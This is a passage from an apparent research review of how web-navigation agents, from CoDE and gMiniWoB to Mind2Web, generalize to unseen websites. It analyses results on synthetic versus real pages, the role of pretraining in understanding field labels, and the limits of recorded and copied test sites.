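The agent was small, with about 104,500 parameters and a design similar to QWeb's. It trained for about a week on a single CPU, without demonstrations. Gur and colleagues tested it on five websites that it had never trained on, and compared CoDE with three other ways of generating practice sites: PAIRED; ALP, which rewarded the generator when the agent's score changed from one attempt to the next; and a method that added more parts on a fixed schedule.

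| Test website | Elements | Instruction fields | CoDE | PAIRED | ALP | Fixed schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login | 35 | 5 | 92% | 20% | 23% | 3% |
| Address | 38 | 7 | 98% | 8% | 15% | 0% |
| Payment | 49 | 5 | 93% | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| Flight booking | 60 | 7 | 95% | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Shopping (several pages) | 183 | 12 | 95% | 6% | 6% | 0% |

These results are the best evidence from the period that an agent could handle a new page made of familiar parts. A single agent did well on all five websites, and its success rate stayed around 90% or higher when the researchers added more parts to them.

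The individual fields were very familiar to the agent, though. The 24 primitives marked as active consist of five login fields, seven address fields, five payment fields and seven flight fields. These counts match the four single-page test sites exactly, so the tests apparently used every active primitive and no others. The agent had practiced entering a destination airport many times before it saw the flight form, and only the combination and order of the fields were new.

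The comparison with the other generators doesn't measure the effect of variety, because all of them used the same 40 primitives and differed in which website they gave the agent to practice on next. Gur and colleagues also tried combining parts at random. This produced plenty of variety, but the websites were so complex that the agents never began to learn the training task, which explains their low scores. Variety alone was therefore not enough, though it may have been necessary for CoDE's success. A direct test would have trained one copy of the agent on a few fixed arrangements and another on thousands, with everything else unchanged.

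### Parts from 200 real websites

Gur and colleagues then replaced the 40 handmade primitives with 3,500 taken from 200 real websites for changing passwords, ordering food and shopping. These allow about 10^31 different practice sites. They tested the agent on pages from websites that they had kept out of training, again at four levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty | Login | Shopping | Address | Flight booking | Payment |
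|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | 62% | 44% | 36% | 29% | 23% |
| Level 2 | 63% | 36% | 25% | 25% | 18% |
| Level 3 | 55% | 34% | 29% | 31% | 12% |
| Level 4 (hardest) | 44% | 31% | 38% | 23% | 9% |

The researchers tested the agent on pages they had assembled from pieces of real web pages. The agent never visited a live site, although the paper describes the results as performance on real websites.

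These scores average about 33%, compared with almost 95% on the synthetic sites. Gur and colleagues attribute the differences between tasks to the kinds of parts they had collected, which were mostly username, password and address fields. This explanation fits the login scores, but the agent did worse on address forms than on shopping sites, even though address fields were common in training.

Success at flight booking fell from 95% to between 23% and 31%. The flight test used the same primitives as before, so the drop is not evidence that the agent couldn't read a real airline's form. Gur and colleagues attribute it to the skewed mix of training parts. If the new stock of 3,500 had only seven flight fields, like the original 40 primitives, and the generator chose parts uniformly at random, flight fields would make up 0.2% of its choices instead of 17.5%. The real generator learns to prefer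 some parts over others, so these percentages are only a rough guide to how little practice the agent may have had with flights.

This explanation is plausible, though the researchers didn't test it by adding more flight parts and training again. The agent may also have been too small to learn thousands of different parts in the time it had. Their table contains only scores on unseen pages, so it doesn't show how well the agent learned its training sites.

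### Recombining known parts and recognizing unknown ones

Gur and colleagues also ran the reverse test, training the agent on parts of real websites and then trying it on the handmade pages. Its success rate ranged from 90% on address forms to 0% on enter-text, a MiniWoB task in which the agent types one word into a box and submits it.

The 90% shows that an agent of this generation could sometimes recognize parts it had never seen. Page length and complexity don't explain the 0% on enter-text, which has only six page elements and one instruction field. An agent trained on the handmade primitives solved it every time. Perhaps the agent that scored 0% had learned to look for a field name on or near each box, and this box had no useful name. Gur and colleagues call the results surprising and leave open when this kind of transfer works.

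The same training produced 90% on handmade address forms, which were unfamiliar to the agent, but only 25% to 38% on address forms made from real parts, the kind it had practiced on. The real forms were probably harder, perhaps because real HTML is messier. If so, part of the drop from 95% to 33% came from the pages' difficulty rather than their unfamiliarity.

In these experiments, CoDE's agent was very good at recombining known parts, even in a new order, but it did not reliably recognize unknown parts. Rearrangement alone is therefore less likely to explain why learned agents failed on real websites. However, gMiniWoB rearranged whole parts and kept each label beside its box, while a programmer redesigning a real page may separate the two.

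### More websites in training

Recent experiments vary the number and kind of websites more directly, although all of them start from pretrained models. For *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) collected 292,092 training tasks on 127,645 real websites. They removed every test website from the training set, so all 1,167 test tasks were on unseen sites. RL raised an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate on these tasks from 26.2% to 42.9%. GPT-5, which had no training on WebGym, scored 29.8% on a sample of the test tasks.

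To measure the effect of variety, Bai and colleagues removed half of the subject areas from the training set without changing the training method. The best score fell from 34.5% to 31.0%. The smaller set still had about 150,000 tasks for only 36,000 training episodes, so the agent wasn't simply repeating tasks more often. The drop supports the view that varied websites help an agent generalize.

However, restoring the missing subject areas raised the score by only 3.5 points, while allowing fewer steps in each training episode raised the best score by almost 5. Even the reduced training set was far more varied than MiniWoB, so the 3.5-point gain can't be used to estimate the benefit of going from one flight form to a hundred, which may be much larger than the benefit of adding the last ten thousand.

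An agent trained only on easy tasks reached 36.9%, compared with 34.5% for one trained mostly on medium and hard tasks. Bai and colleagues think this is because the easy tasks covered many more websites than the hard ones.

Training on generated websites can now work as well as training on recordings of real ones. In *Weblica*, Kar, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) had a coding model write more than 2,500 websites and also recorded thousands of real ones for replay. An agent trained on the generated sites averaged 35.6% on three tests with live websites, compared with 33.8% for one trained on the recordings and 24.8% for the same model before training. The generated sites had an advantage because the researchers chose which skills they should exercise partly by studying a model's attempts at one of the three tests. *InfiniteWeb* (2026) reports that training on generated sites produced a smaller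 gain on that test, from 23.0% to 28.7%.

Kar and colleagues also had to add variety, because without further instructions the coding model produced websites with similar content and a similar look. They solved this by giving the model, for each site, a random subject from a list of 1,160 and one of 961 visual styles. In gMiniWoB, by contrast, new combinations would still have come from the same 40 parts.

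### When practice elsewhere hurts

Training on more kinds of tasks doesn't always help. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained language models with RL in one of five text-based environments and tested them in the other four. The environments were an online shop, a search engine, a household simulator, a crafting game and a grid world called BabyAI.

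Training raised the score of Xi and colleagues' larger model by an average of 41 points in the training environment, but by only 3.4 points in the others. Transfer was much greater between some pairs of environments. Training on the search engine raised the shop score from 28.6% to 47.1%, and Xi and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to write better queries and pick out the useful information in long results.

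By contrast, training in BabyAI lowered the shop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI gives the agent a list of valid actions at every step, and the researchers think the model came to depend on that list. Training in the crafting game alone raised the shop score to 38.3%. Adding BabyAI training afterward made the training more varied but lowered the score to 23.0%, below the original 28.6%.

Only one of the five environments is a website, so these figures don't predict how a web agent would do on a second airline's form. But they suggest that an agent can learn to rely on help that its practice environment provides and other environments don't. An agent trained in gMiniWoB could come to rely on its tidy labels in the same way.

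*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) links better transfer to how much information the agent has to process at each step in the training environment and how much planning the task requires. It also recommends adding small random changes to what the agent sees. By these standards, the distracting banners and footers in gMiniWoB were probably useful, while a tiny MiniWoB page with a single button was poor training.

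### Practicing one skill at a time

An agent that can do each part of a task may still fail to combine them. Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Back to Basics* using MiniWeb, a set of 65 synthetic websites built around 37 basic interactions, such as setting a slider or choosing a date. They call these interactions primitives, a term Gur and colleagues use for parts of a page. Pham-Dinh and colleagues kept 13 of the websites out of training.

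They fine-tuned a small model on 3,128 recordings, most of which showed a single interaction. On the held-out websites, its success at single interactions rose from 55.3% to 80.3%. Its success at complete tasks hardly changed:

| Model | Complete tasks on held-out MiniWeb sites |
|---|---|
| One agent, untrained | 38.7% |
| One agent, trained on single interactions | 39.2% |
| Planner with an untrained agent | 45.2% |
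| Planner with an agent trained on complete tasks | 47.8% |
| Planner with an agent trained on single interactions | 58.1% |

On its own, the trained agent often stopped after one interaction, because most of its training recordings ended that way. On three other benchmarks, it did worse than before training. The researchers then added a planner, an untrained copy of the model that divides the task into short instructions such as "set the minimum rating to 4 stars". With the planner, the trained agent improved on all four tests. The held-out sites had only 62 complete tasks, so the exact differences in the table are uncertain.

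These results suggest that completing a web task takes more than learning small skills, because something must also select them and put them in order. In CoDE, the agent practiced on whole websites, so it learned the skills and how to combine them at the same time. Its instructions also listed every field to fill in, which left much less to plan than a request like "find me a good café".

Pham-Dinh and colleagues also found a pattern with dragging that resembles the flight-booking result. They labeled the interactions in four existing sets of web tasks, and only 0.3% of the labels involved dragging. The ten models they tested passed 12.4% of the dragging steps on MiniWeb, by far their worst result for any kind of interaction. The six models built for web or computer use did worse at dragging than the four general ones, although they were better at typing. Too little practice is a likely cause,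 as it was for the flight fields, though dragging also requires unusual precision.

### Changing the websites instead of the agents

All of these methods try to prepare agents for whatever pages people have built. In *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web*, Lù, Kamath and colleagues (2025) consider that approach misguided and propose that websites offer agents a separate, standardized interface called an Agentic Web Interface.

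They argue that neither a screenshot nor the DOM suits an agent. A screenshot leaves out anything inside a closed menu, while the DOM can exceed a million tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), most of them irrelevant to the task. At $2 per million tokens, a 20-step task on such pages would cost about $40. Redesigning a page's code or appearance can also change what an agent receives. The programming interfaces many companies already offer don't solve the problem, because they usually allow far fewer actions than the website.

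Lù and colleagues set out six principles for the new interface. It should follow a common standard, keep people in control, include safeguards, give agents only the information they need, cost little to run, and be easy for developers to maintain. They also suggest shared high-level actions that would have the same result on every site. An agent could then call the same "search flights" action on any airline's website, regardless of where the origin box was or how it was labeled.

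In principle, this would remove much of the difficulty of new layouts and unfamiliar parts, since an agent would only need to learn the interface once. It would help less with planning, because an agent that stops after the first of three necessary actions would still stop too early even if the actions had standard names.

The main obstacle is adoption, because an agent would still need to use ordinary pages on every website without the new interface. Lù and colleagues believe site owners would have a reason to cooperate, since a separate interface could queue agents so they don't slow the site down for people. They also expect coding agents to reduce the work involved. They offer no prototype because they want researchers, developers and users to design the standard together. Their proposal therefore has no test results to compare with CoDE's.

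## Understanding the words on a page: the effect of pretraining

Without a shared interface like the one Lù and colleagues proposed, each airline chooses its own words. One form labels the departure date "Depart", another "Leaving" and a third "Outbound". People know that all three mean the same date, even on a website they have never visited. An agent also needs this semantic knowledge of which words refer to the same thing. Most early agents could learn it only from practice tasks whose wording hardly changed. Pretraining on ordinary text is another way to learn it.

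### Why matching words isn't enough

Suppose the instruction has a field called "departure date" and the form has two boxes, labeled "Outbound" and "Return date". QWeb's word-overlap score is 0 for "Outbound" and 1/3 for "Return date", because "departure date" and "Return date" share one of their three distinct words. An agent that relied on this score would type the departure date into the return box. A program that also ignored word endings might match "departure" with "Depart", but it would still miss "Leaving" and "Outbound".

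The early agents also had word embeddings, which could in principle connect "Outbound" with "departure". But when embeddings are trained from scratch, a word gets a useful one only if it appears in training. If "Outbound" never appears on the practice pages, its embedding keeps its random initial values, or the agent treats it as an unknown word.

Pretraining uses far more text. Google's language model T5, for example, learned by filling in gaps where words had been removed from passages. "Outbound" and "departure" fit many of the same gaps, so the network tends to represent them similarly before it has processed any web forms.

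### The synonym task

Liu and colleagues included a small test of semantic knowledge in MiniWoB++. In the examples on Farama Foundation's *click-checkboxes* page, the ordinary checkbox task uses random strings such as "91YPF" and "nd7Qt", so exact matching is enough. An example on the foundation's *click-checkboxes-soft* page instead has the instruction "select words similar to brave, chubby, depraved". DOMNet's match embedding doesn't help there, because the words to select differ from the words in the instruction.

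| Method | Exact strings | Similar words |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning, then RL | 98% | 51% |
| Workflow policy alone | 81% | 34% |
| Workflow-guided exploration | 100% | 94% |

The cloned agent lost 47 points after the switch to synonyms, while the agent trained with workflow-guided exploration lost only 6. Both agents used DOMNet and 10 demonstrations. They started training with the same semantic knowledge, so a lack of it at that stage can't fully explain the 51%.

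The better training method probably helped by supplying more examples. The task has at most six checkboxes to tick, so 10 demonstrations contain at most 60 pairs of similar words. Practice produces many more rewarded episodes, each of which gives DOMNet more correct pairs to learn from. The workflow policy can't express "click a synonym", but it can click checkboxes at random and sometimes pick the right ones.

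The 94% doesn't show that DOMNet understood synonyms in general, because Liu and colleagues don't report testing it on words left out of training. If the template draws on a fixed list, the agent could have learned each pair separately and still be unable to connect "Outbound" with "departure".

DOMNet may also have benefited from pretraining. The setup instructions for the code for *Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) include downloading GloVe, a set of word embeddings pretrained on a large text corpus. In GloVe, words that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings. The paper doesn't mention GloVe, and the instructions don't explain where the program uses it. If DOMNet started from these embeddings, its 94% isn't an example of success without pretraining.

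Liu and colleagues also varied the wording of whole instructions by asking people to paraphrase those for an email task, so that "Forward Bob's message to Alice" might become "Email Alice the email I got from Bob". With workflow-guided exploration, DOMNet succeeded 93% of the time on instructions held out of training, compared with 99% when it received the instruction as separate fields. The cloned agent fell from 43% to 28%. The result is encouraging for new instructions, although the held-out ones may have been familiar sentences with new names in them. The email page kept its usual wording, so the result is not evidence about new labels.

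### The same networks with and without pretraining

*Understanding HTML with Large Language Models*, by a team at Google, came closest to a controlled test of pretraining. The team trained three networks, each with and without pretraining, on the same 12,000 MiniWoB demonstrations, about 200 per task. Each model worked like WebN-T5, naming elements by their reference numbers, and learned by cloning alone.

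| Network | Parameters | Without pretraining | With pretraining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 800 million | 18.1% | 46.4% | 28.3 points |
| LaMDA | 1 billion | 15.6% | 48.8% | 33.2 points |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 11.1% | 51.8% | 40.7 points |

These very large gains didn't require pretraining on web pages. T5's pretraining text contained no HTML, though LaMDA's included some code.

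However, much of the gain may have little to do with knowing what words mean. The Google team found that models without pretraining matched the pretrained ones only on tasks that need simple text matching. They give the ordinary checkbox task as an example of one where pretraining was essential, but its labels are random strings, so knowing synonyms can't have helped. Pretraining must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the models better at copying strings or keeping track of which boxes they had already ticked.

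The models without pretraining also often wrote invalid actions, such as by putting something other than a whole number where the element's number belonged. DOMNet, QWeb and DOM-Q-Net chose from the elements on the page and couldn't make this mistake, so pretraining would probably have helped them less.

Another reason for caution is that T5-3B did worse than T5-large without pretraining but better with it. Twelve thousand demonstrations are probably too few to train billions of parameters from scratch. Small networks don't have this problem, and DOM-Q-Net solved most of its tasks using RL without pretraining. The T5 comparison therefore shows that pretraining matters a great deal for large networks trained on few demonstrations, but not that the early agents failed because they lacked it.

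MiniWoB also offers few chances for semantic knowledge to help, because pages like the login form never change their labels. All of the test tasks appeared in the training demonstrations. A benefit that appears only when a new site uses different words would barely show up in these scores.

Memorized reference numbers may also account for part of the scores, since shuffling the numbers lowered a smaller T5's success rate by 11 points in the experiment described earlier. The models without pretraining could have learned the same shortcut, so it's unclear whether memorization increased or reduced the difference between the two columns.

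### T5 compared with CC-Net

The pretrained T5-3B also did better than the version of CC-Net trained by behavioral cloning. On the 48 tasks both attempted, its success rate was 16 points higher, although it learned from about 200 times fewer demonstrations. Besides pretraining, the models differed in how they selected elements, since T5 named an element directly while CC-Net had to move a mouse to it.

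Still, pretraining must have contributed a good deal to T5's advantage, because choosing elements directly wasn't enough. Without pretraining, T5-large scored only 18.1%, well below the 32.0% that CC-Net averaged with cloning alone on a similar set of tasks. But pretraining didn't replace RL, since CC-Net with both cloning and RL still did far better.

A larger pretrained model can make better use of what it learned from text. In *Navigating WebAI*, Thil and colleagues report an average success rate of about 43.5% for T5-large and 39.8% for the smaller T5-base. They note that the larger model did better on the synonym task and attribute this to its stronger language skills.

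Pretrained models can also learn to use the structure of a page. The Google team removed the closing tags from the test pages, so the elements and their order stayed the same but the pages no longer marked where each container ended. T5-3B's success rate fell from 51.8% to 45.4%. The model evidently made some use of the nesting, but it could still complete most of the tasks it had completed with the tags in place.

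Researchers at Google DeepMind later pretrained a model, HTML-T5, on HTML as well. They collected 3.41 million pieces of real web pages, each containing a label and its matching input field, then removed parts of the text and trained the model to fill them in. Short gaps often covered only fragments such as "id=", so the researchers used longer ones that were more likely to contain something meaningful. *A Real-World WebAgent with Planning, Long Context Understanding, and Program Synthesis* reports that HTML-T5's success rate on MiniWoB was 18.7% higher than that of the 2022 agent. But HTML-T5 also had a different attention mechanism, so this doesn't isolate the benefit of pretraining on HTML.

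### Recognizing fields on real shopping pages

Real forms are a better test of the value of semantic knowledge, because many different programmers chose the labels. The 2022 Google team used 28,000 labeled examples from the payment and checkout pages of real shopping websites. Each model received a short piece of HTML with one element marked and had to assign the element to one of 66 categories, such as "email" or "new password".

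| Network | Without pretraining | With pretraining | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | 76.4% | 87.0% | 10.6 points |
| T5-3B | 77.2% | 87.7% | 10.5 points |
| PaLM-8B | 73.3% | 86.6% | 13.3 points |

The gain is much smaller than on MiniWoB, but it is better evidence that pretraining helps a model recognize fields. Pretraining also mattered more than size here, since a pretrained BERT model with 39 million parameters scored 84.4%, about 11 points more than an 8-billion-parameter PaLM without pretraining.

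Pretraining also reduced the number of examples needed. The pretrained T5-3B did better with 1,000 labeled examples than the version without pretraining did with the full labeled set. The pretrained model got every test case right in the "new password" category, which had only 56 training examples.

Even so, the models without pretraining were right about three-quarters of the time, so they could learn much of this vocabulary from labeled forms alone. The researchers don't say whether their training and test examples came from different websites. If the two sets shared sites, the scores without pretraining may be inflated, since a model could have learned those sites' particular labels.

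Pretraining without task-specific training was much less useful. PaLM-540B, a far larger model, reached 45.6% accuracy when given one example of each category in its prompt. Some of the errors were in wording, since the model often identified a field roughly correctly but didn't give the researchers' exact label, answering "name_first" instead of "first_name", for example. Correcting such differences and shortening the examples raised accuracy to 64.2%, still below that of the small BERT model.

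The amount of surrounding HTML mattered about as much as pretraining. With much more of it, the pretrained T5-3B's score fell from 87.7% to 75.8%, slightly below what the model without pretraining scored on short pieces. T5 could process only 512 tokens at once, so some useful text may have been cut off, and the model had more irrelevant text to ignore. Too little context also caused errors. Of the 50 errors the researchers examined by hand, 16 came from missing information in the HTML and 4 from misleading nearby text.

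In a further experiment, the Google team did hold out websites, using different web domains for training and testing. Models received a field from a real page and had to find the text that described it. T5-3B produced exactly the right text 84.0% of the time, while a simple rule that took the nearest description in the HTML was right 57.4% of the time. So on real pages, a field's label is often not the closest one in the code, whereas in gMiniWoB each label sits beside its field.

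The researchers randomly changed the tags of the labels so that a model couldn't just look for an element marked "label". The pretrained model still scored 84.0%, which suggests that it can connect labels and fields on unfamiliar websites. But the researchers didn't run this test without pretraining, so it is unclear how much of that ability came from pretraining.

### Commands for unseen home pages

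Pasupat and colleagues had already tested whether models could match commands in everyday language to elements on real home pages not seen in training. Crowdworkers wrote the commands and earned a bonus if they avoided the element's exact wording. The researchers split the data by page, with 70% for training, 10% for development and 20% for testing. Because they collected only the home pages of popular websites, nearly all the test pages should come from websites that were not in the training data.

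The commands often required some knowledge of language. In a sample of 200, 15.5% paraphrased the element's text, such as "click sign in" for a "Login" link. Another 18% described a goal, such as "change language" for a box containing the word "English".

A model that searched for matching words, like a simple search engine, chose the correct element 36.55% of the time. Pasupat and colleagues' main model, which averaged the embeddings of a command's words and started from pretrained GloVe vectors, scored 56.05%. A third model compared the command and the element word by word and scored 50.74%. The main model's 19.5-point advantage over word search reflects training and pretraining combined. The researchers didn't test it without GloVe, so we can't tell how much pretraining contributed.

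They then examined 100 commands from the development pages that at least one of the two neural models had got wrong:

| Cause of error | Averaged embeddings | Word-by-word comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Missed matching text | 26.8% | 11.6% |
| Chose an element with misleading matching text | 3.8% | 14.2% |
| Misunderstood a paraphrase | 8.9% | 7.9% |
| Misunderstood a description | 12.1% | 17.4% |
| Failed to reason about position or other elements | 15.9% | 13.7% |
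| Chose a less prominent element | 19.8% | 24.8% |
| Faulty annotation | 12.7% | 10.5% |

Paraphrases and descriptions account for 21% of the main model's errors and 25% of the other model's. Better semantic knowledge could have prevented a good number of these, but most errors had other causes. In the main model's largest group of errors, the right words were on the page and the model still missed them. For example, "click customised garages" referred to a link called "Customised Garages, Canopies & Carports". Averaging the words helps the model recognize similar meanings but loses the exact wording.

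Many of the remaining errors involved pages with several plausible answers. When a page had two "Sign In" buttons, for example, the annotators usually meant the more prominent one. Knowing that "log in" means "sign in" doesn't help a model choose between them. Pasupat and colleagues suggest that models should learn to prefer prominent elements.

### One website for training, two for testing

In *FLIN*, Mazumder and Riva (2020) tested transfer between nine named websites, three each for restaurants, hotels and shopping. In each group, they trained a model on one site and tested it on that site and the other two.

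FLIN chooses from a list of a page's actions rather than from raw page elements. Each action has a name and the details a user can specify. OpenTable's search action, for instance, is named "Let's go" and accepts a date, a time, a number of people and a search term. Yelp's corresponding action is named "search" and accepts only a search term and a location. A separate program extracted these lists, and the researchers corrected its mistakes by hand.

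FLIN first scores how similar each action is to the user's command. A pretrained BERT model then finds the phrase in the command that gives each detail, such as "7 in the evening" for the time. Finally, FLIN compares that phrase with the options on the website, such as "7:00 PM", using learned embeddings and spelling similarity.

| Website | Use | Correct action | Action and all details correct |
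|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTable | Training | 93.7% | 67.9% |
| Yelp | Held out | 92.6% | 70.3% |
| Bookatable | Held out | 73.2% | 54.3% |
| Hotels.com | Training | 93.9% | 64.3% |
| Hyatt | Held out | 74.0% | 18.7% |
| Radisson | Held out | 45.5% | 14.6% |
| REI | Training | 91.3% | 66.8% |
| eBay | Held out | 89.7% | 32.7% |
| Macy's | Held out | 87.8% | 17.6% |

FLIN's share of completely correct answers averaged 66% on the training websites, using commands held out of training, and 35% on the held-out websites. FLIN received a tidy list of actions and never had to deal with layout, so the drop must have other causes, such as different names, different options or harder commands. This is strong evidence that new websites would remain difficult even for an agent that could handle any page layout.

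Choosing the action was the easier part, with average accuracy falling from 93% to 77% while the share of completely correct answers fell by almost half. FLIN did about as well on Yelp as on OpenTable, so transfer could work well between websites with similar functions.

Mazumder and Riva also tried matching values by meaning alone and by spelling alone. On the held-out websites, matching by meaning was completely correct 23% of the time on average and matching by spelling 18%, compared with 35% for both together. An agent seems to need both, as Pasupat and colleagues' errors also suggest. But on Radisson's site, matching by meaning alone was completely correct 22.1% of the time, compared with 14.6% for the full system.

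The researchers examined 135 errors, 15 from each website. In 36% of them, FLIN failed to recognize a detail that the user had to choose from a list, and in 29% it chose the wrong action. Many of these errors involved functions that the training site didn't have. For example, Hyatt let users ask for special rates, but Hotels.com had no such option. Other errors came from overlapping meanings. Given "apply the kids' shoes filter", FLIN selected the gender "kids" instead of the category "kids footwear".

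New wording lowered accuracy even on familiar websites. Most of FLIN's commands came from templates that two annotators wrote. When Mazumder and Riva used questions from existing dialogue datasets instead, the share of completely correct answers fell to 56.5% on OpenTable, 38.1% on Hotels.com and 42.8% on REI. They didn't test transfer between different kinds of site, such as from restaurants to hotels, because these have few actions in common.

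### Following instructions from help centers

Xu, Masling and colleagues (2021), in *Grounding Open-Domain Instructions to Automate Web Support Tasks*, tested their system, RUSS, on 741 instructions that companies had written for customers. The instructions came from 22 online help centers and covered 80 tasks, such as redeeming a gift card. RUSS had learned to interpret instructions from 1.5 million synthetic examples rather than from these, so both the wording and the web pages were new to it.

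RUSS first translates an instruction into a short formal description of what to do. If the instruction is to enter an order number in the field that says "order number", the description specifies an input box and the text "order number". RUSS then rules out elements of the wrong type or in the wrong place, and uses a pretrained language model to find the remaining element whose text is closest in meaning to the text in the description.

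RUSS predicted the correct action for 76.7% of the instructions. But almost 39% of them didn't involve a page element, only opening a web address or talking to the user. When RUSS did have to find an element, it was right 63.6% of the time. Pasupat and colleagues' model scored 46.5% on the same test.

Xu and colleagues also gave the pretrained language model the whole instruction without translating it first. Its accuracy was 51.1%, more than 12 points below RUSS's. Both versions had the same pretrained knowledge, so the difference came from separating the words that described the element from those that described its type or position.

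If the translation had always been correct, RUSS would have found the right element 73.0% of the time, so most of its failures were in searching the page. It did worst, at 36.7%, on instructions that mentioned a position on the page, and many of these also referred to an icon, such as the three lines that open a menu. On some websites, a button's visible label wasn't stored as text in the DOM. A button might display "Click here" while the only clue RUSS had was a class name such as "next-page-button".

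## Tests on recorded, copied and live websites

Before 2022, most researchers used synthetic pages. The few who trained agents on a real airline's form worked with a recording or a copy of it. FLIN and RUSS were exceptions, because their developers tested them on real websites that weren't in the training data.

### Why researchers avoided live websites

Live websites keep changing, so two agents tested a month apart don't face the same task. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) checked 650 tasks from a dataset of real websites built about two years earlier, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated recorded steps. At a constant rate, that is a loss of about 27% of the remaining tasks each year.

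Agents that learn by trial and error also send a website far more traffic than a person does. DOM-Q-Net needed about 63,000 steps to learn nine small MiniWoB tasks. If each step had sent a request to an airline's server, the airline would have had good reason to block the agent. Mistakes on a live site can also have real consequences, such as buying a ticket for the wrong day.

The hardest problem is probably that real websites provide no reward. A MiniWoB template can score an attempt because the same program generates the instruction. An airline's website lists flights whether the agent searched for October 21 or November 21, and nothing on the page shows whether the date was right. Somebody has to write a separate check for each site or look at the results.

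### Recorded traffic in World of Bits

In 2017, Shi and colleagues tried to solve all of these problems by recording real websites with a proxy, a program that passes messages between a browser and the internet.

1. A person carries out a task on the real website. The proxy saves every request that the browser sends and every response that comes back.

2. During training, the agent uses the website in a browser as usual, but the proxy answers its requests from the saved responses. Nothing reaches the airline.

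3. If an action leads to a request that nobody made during the demonstrations, the proxy has no response to return. The episode ends with zero reward.

4. If the agent submits a form with all the required fields filled in, it earns a reward that depends on the share of fields it got right.

The recording never changes, and the agent can practice on it as often as necessary. But the third rule makes the recorded site much smaller than the real one. If every demonstrator went straight from the search form to the results, an agent that opens another page first, or types the wrong airport and triggers an unrecorded request, fails at once, although it could have gone back on the live site. So recorded sites gave agents little chance to learn how to recover from mistakes, which was already a weakness of behavior cloning.

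Shi and colleagues built two datasets this way. One of them, FormWoB, contains the flight-booking forms of four airline websites. Each query gives the details of a flight, and they used 80% of the queries for training and 20% for testing. Their agent earned 20 to 30% of the human reward on the training queries and 16% on the test queries.

The agent lost between 4 and 14 points on the new queries, but most of its shortfall against humans came from how poorly it had learned the forms it practiced on. Even with perfect transfer, it would have earned less than a third of the human reward. The researchers also trained and tested each model on the same website, so the 16% is a score for new instructions on a familiar form. The dataset included four airlines, so they could have trained an agent on three and tested it on the fourth, but nobody seems to have done this.

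The other dataset, QAWoB, consists of questions that a person can answer by using a real website. Crowdworkers wrote the questions and demonstrated how to find the answers. Each of the 521 question templates has blanks for different values, so one template produces many questions. The tasks vary much more than booking a flight, but again each model was trained on the same website used to test it.

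Neither dataset became a standard test. *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) compares its dataset with six earlier ones, including MiniWoB++ but not FormWoB or QAWoB. The recordings seem to have dropped out of use, but some airline forms survived as rewritten pages. MiniWoB++ has the American Airlines form described earlier, and Liu and colleagues made a copy of the Alaska Airlines task.

### The Alaska Airlines copy

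In the original version of the task, every instruction gives two airports and two dates. The copied site uses a stand-in server and fixes the date at March 1. DOMNet earned an average reward of 0.97 on this copy using one demonstration, while the best earlier result was 0.57 with about 80 demonstrations.

That 0.57 is well above the 16% for flight booking in FormWoB, so either the Alaska form was easier than the other three or the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

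A partly correct form earns partial credit, so the average reward can be higher than the success rate. If the reward equals the share of correct fields, one mistake in the four-field version lowers the reward by 0.25, and an average of 0.97 requires at least 88% of the forms to be completely correct. DOMNet also earned 0.86 on a harder version, which added a checkbox for one-way flights, a passenger counter and a seat menu inside a folded section. That score is much weaker evidence of success, because an agent that made exactly one mistake on every seven-field form would average 6/7, or about 0.86, without completing any form correctly.

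In the four-field test, DOMNet learned an airline's own page almost perfectly once it could practice there, so the 2017 agent's design and training must have contributed a lot to its low score.

The fixed date removed another difficulty. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the instruction gives departure day 6 and return day 16, without a month. The learned workflow opens the calendar, clicks the text that matches the day and clicks "Done". It has no step for changing the month and doesn't need one when the date is fixed at March 1. On the live site, the workflow would probably fail from the 7th of each month onward, because the 6th would be in the past.

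Liu and colleagues conclude that their method can handle long tasks on real-world websites. Their experiment covered one page on one day.

### Mind2Web: recordings with whole websites held out

In 2018, Pasupat and colleagues tested models on real home pages held out from training, but each command required choosing only one element. Mind2Web extended this kind of test to complete tasks. Deng and colleagues chose 137 popular websites, and crowdworkers proposed and demonstrated 2,350 tasks on them, averaging 7.3 actions each. The instructions state a goal instead of listing the fields to fill in.

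The researchers used 1,009 tasks for training and divided the rest into three test sets. Their system, MindAct, uses a small language model to pick 50 likely elements from the page. A larger model then chooses among these through a series of multiple-choice questions. The table gives the results with Flan-T5 XL, a pretrained model that they trained further on the Mind2Web recordings.

| Test set | What is held out | Tasks | Correct steps | Complete tasks |
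|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-task | Tasks, on familiar websites | 252 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| Cross-website | Websites, in familiar subject areas | 177 | 38.9% | 5.1% |
| Cross-domain | Two whole subject areas and all their websites | 912 | 39.6% | 2.9% |

The model's per-step score fell by 13 points on new websites, but it fell no further when the subject area was also new. Deng and colleagues conclude that the difficulty came mainly from differences in how websites are designed and how they respond to users, and less from the subject matter. They suggest that pretrained models can already break a task into sensible parts but have more trouble carrying out those parts on a particular site.

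This is good evidence about the fourth of the five steps, a new website, though the score on familiar websites may be too high. According to *AdaptAgent* (2024), many tasks in the cross-task test overlap substantially with training tasks on the same website, so some of the 13-point drop may come from nearly repeated tasks. The first-stage filter explains little of the drop, since it kept the correct element 88.9% of the time on familiar websites and 85.3% on new ones.

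Measured by completed tasks, however, the gap between familiar and new websites was only 0.1 points, because MindAct hardly ever finished a task on either. Judged by this gap alone, the system would appear to generalize almost perfectly.

Mind2Web also inherited a problem from World of Bits. The model chooses each step from the page that the human demonstrator reached, so its earlier mistakes don't affect later steps. The step scores therefore overstate how well it would perform on live websites. But a different route that would also have worked counts as a failure because nobody recorded it, which makes the score for complete tasks too strict. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing on live websites with human help.

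By 2026, OpenAI was using Mind2Web to measure speed. In its September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that the new model and updated software complete Mind2Web tasks 1.9 times as fast as before.

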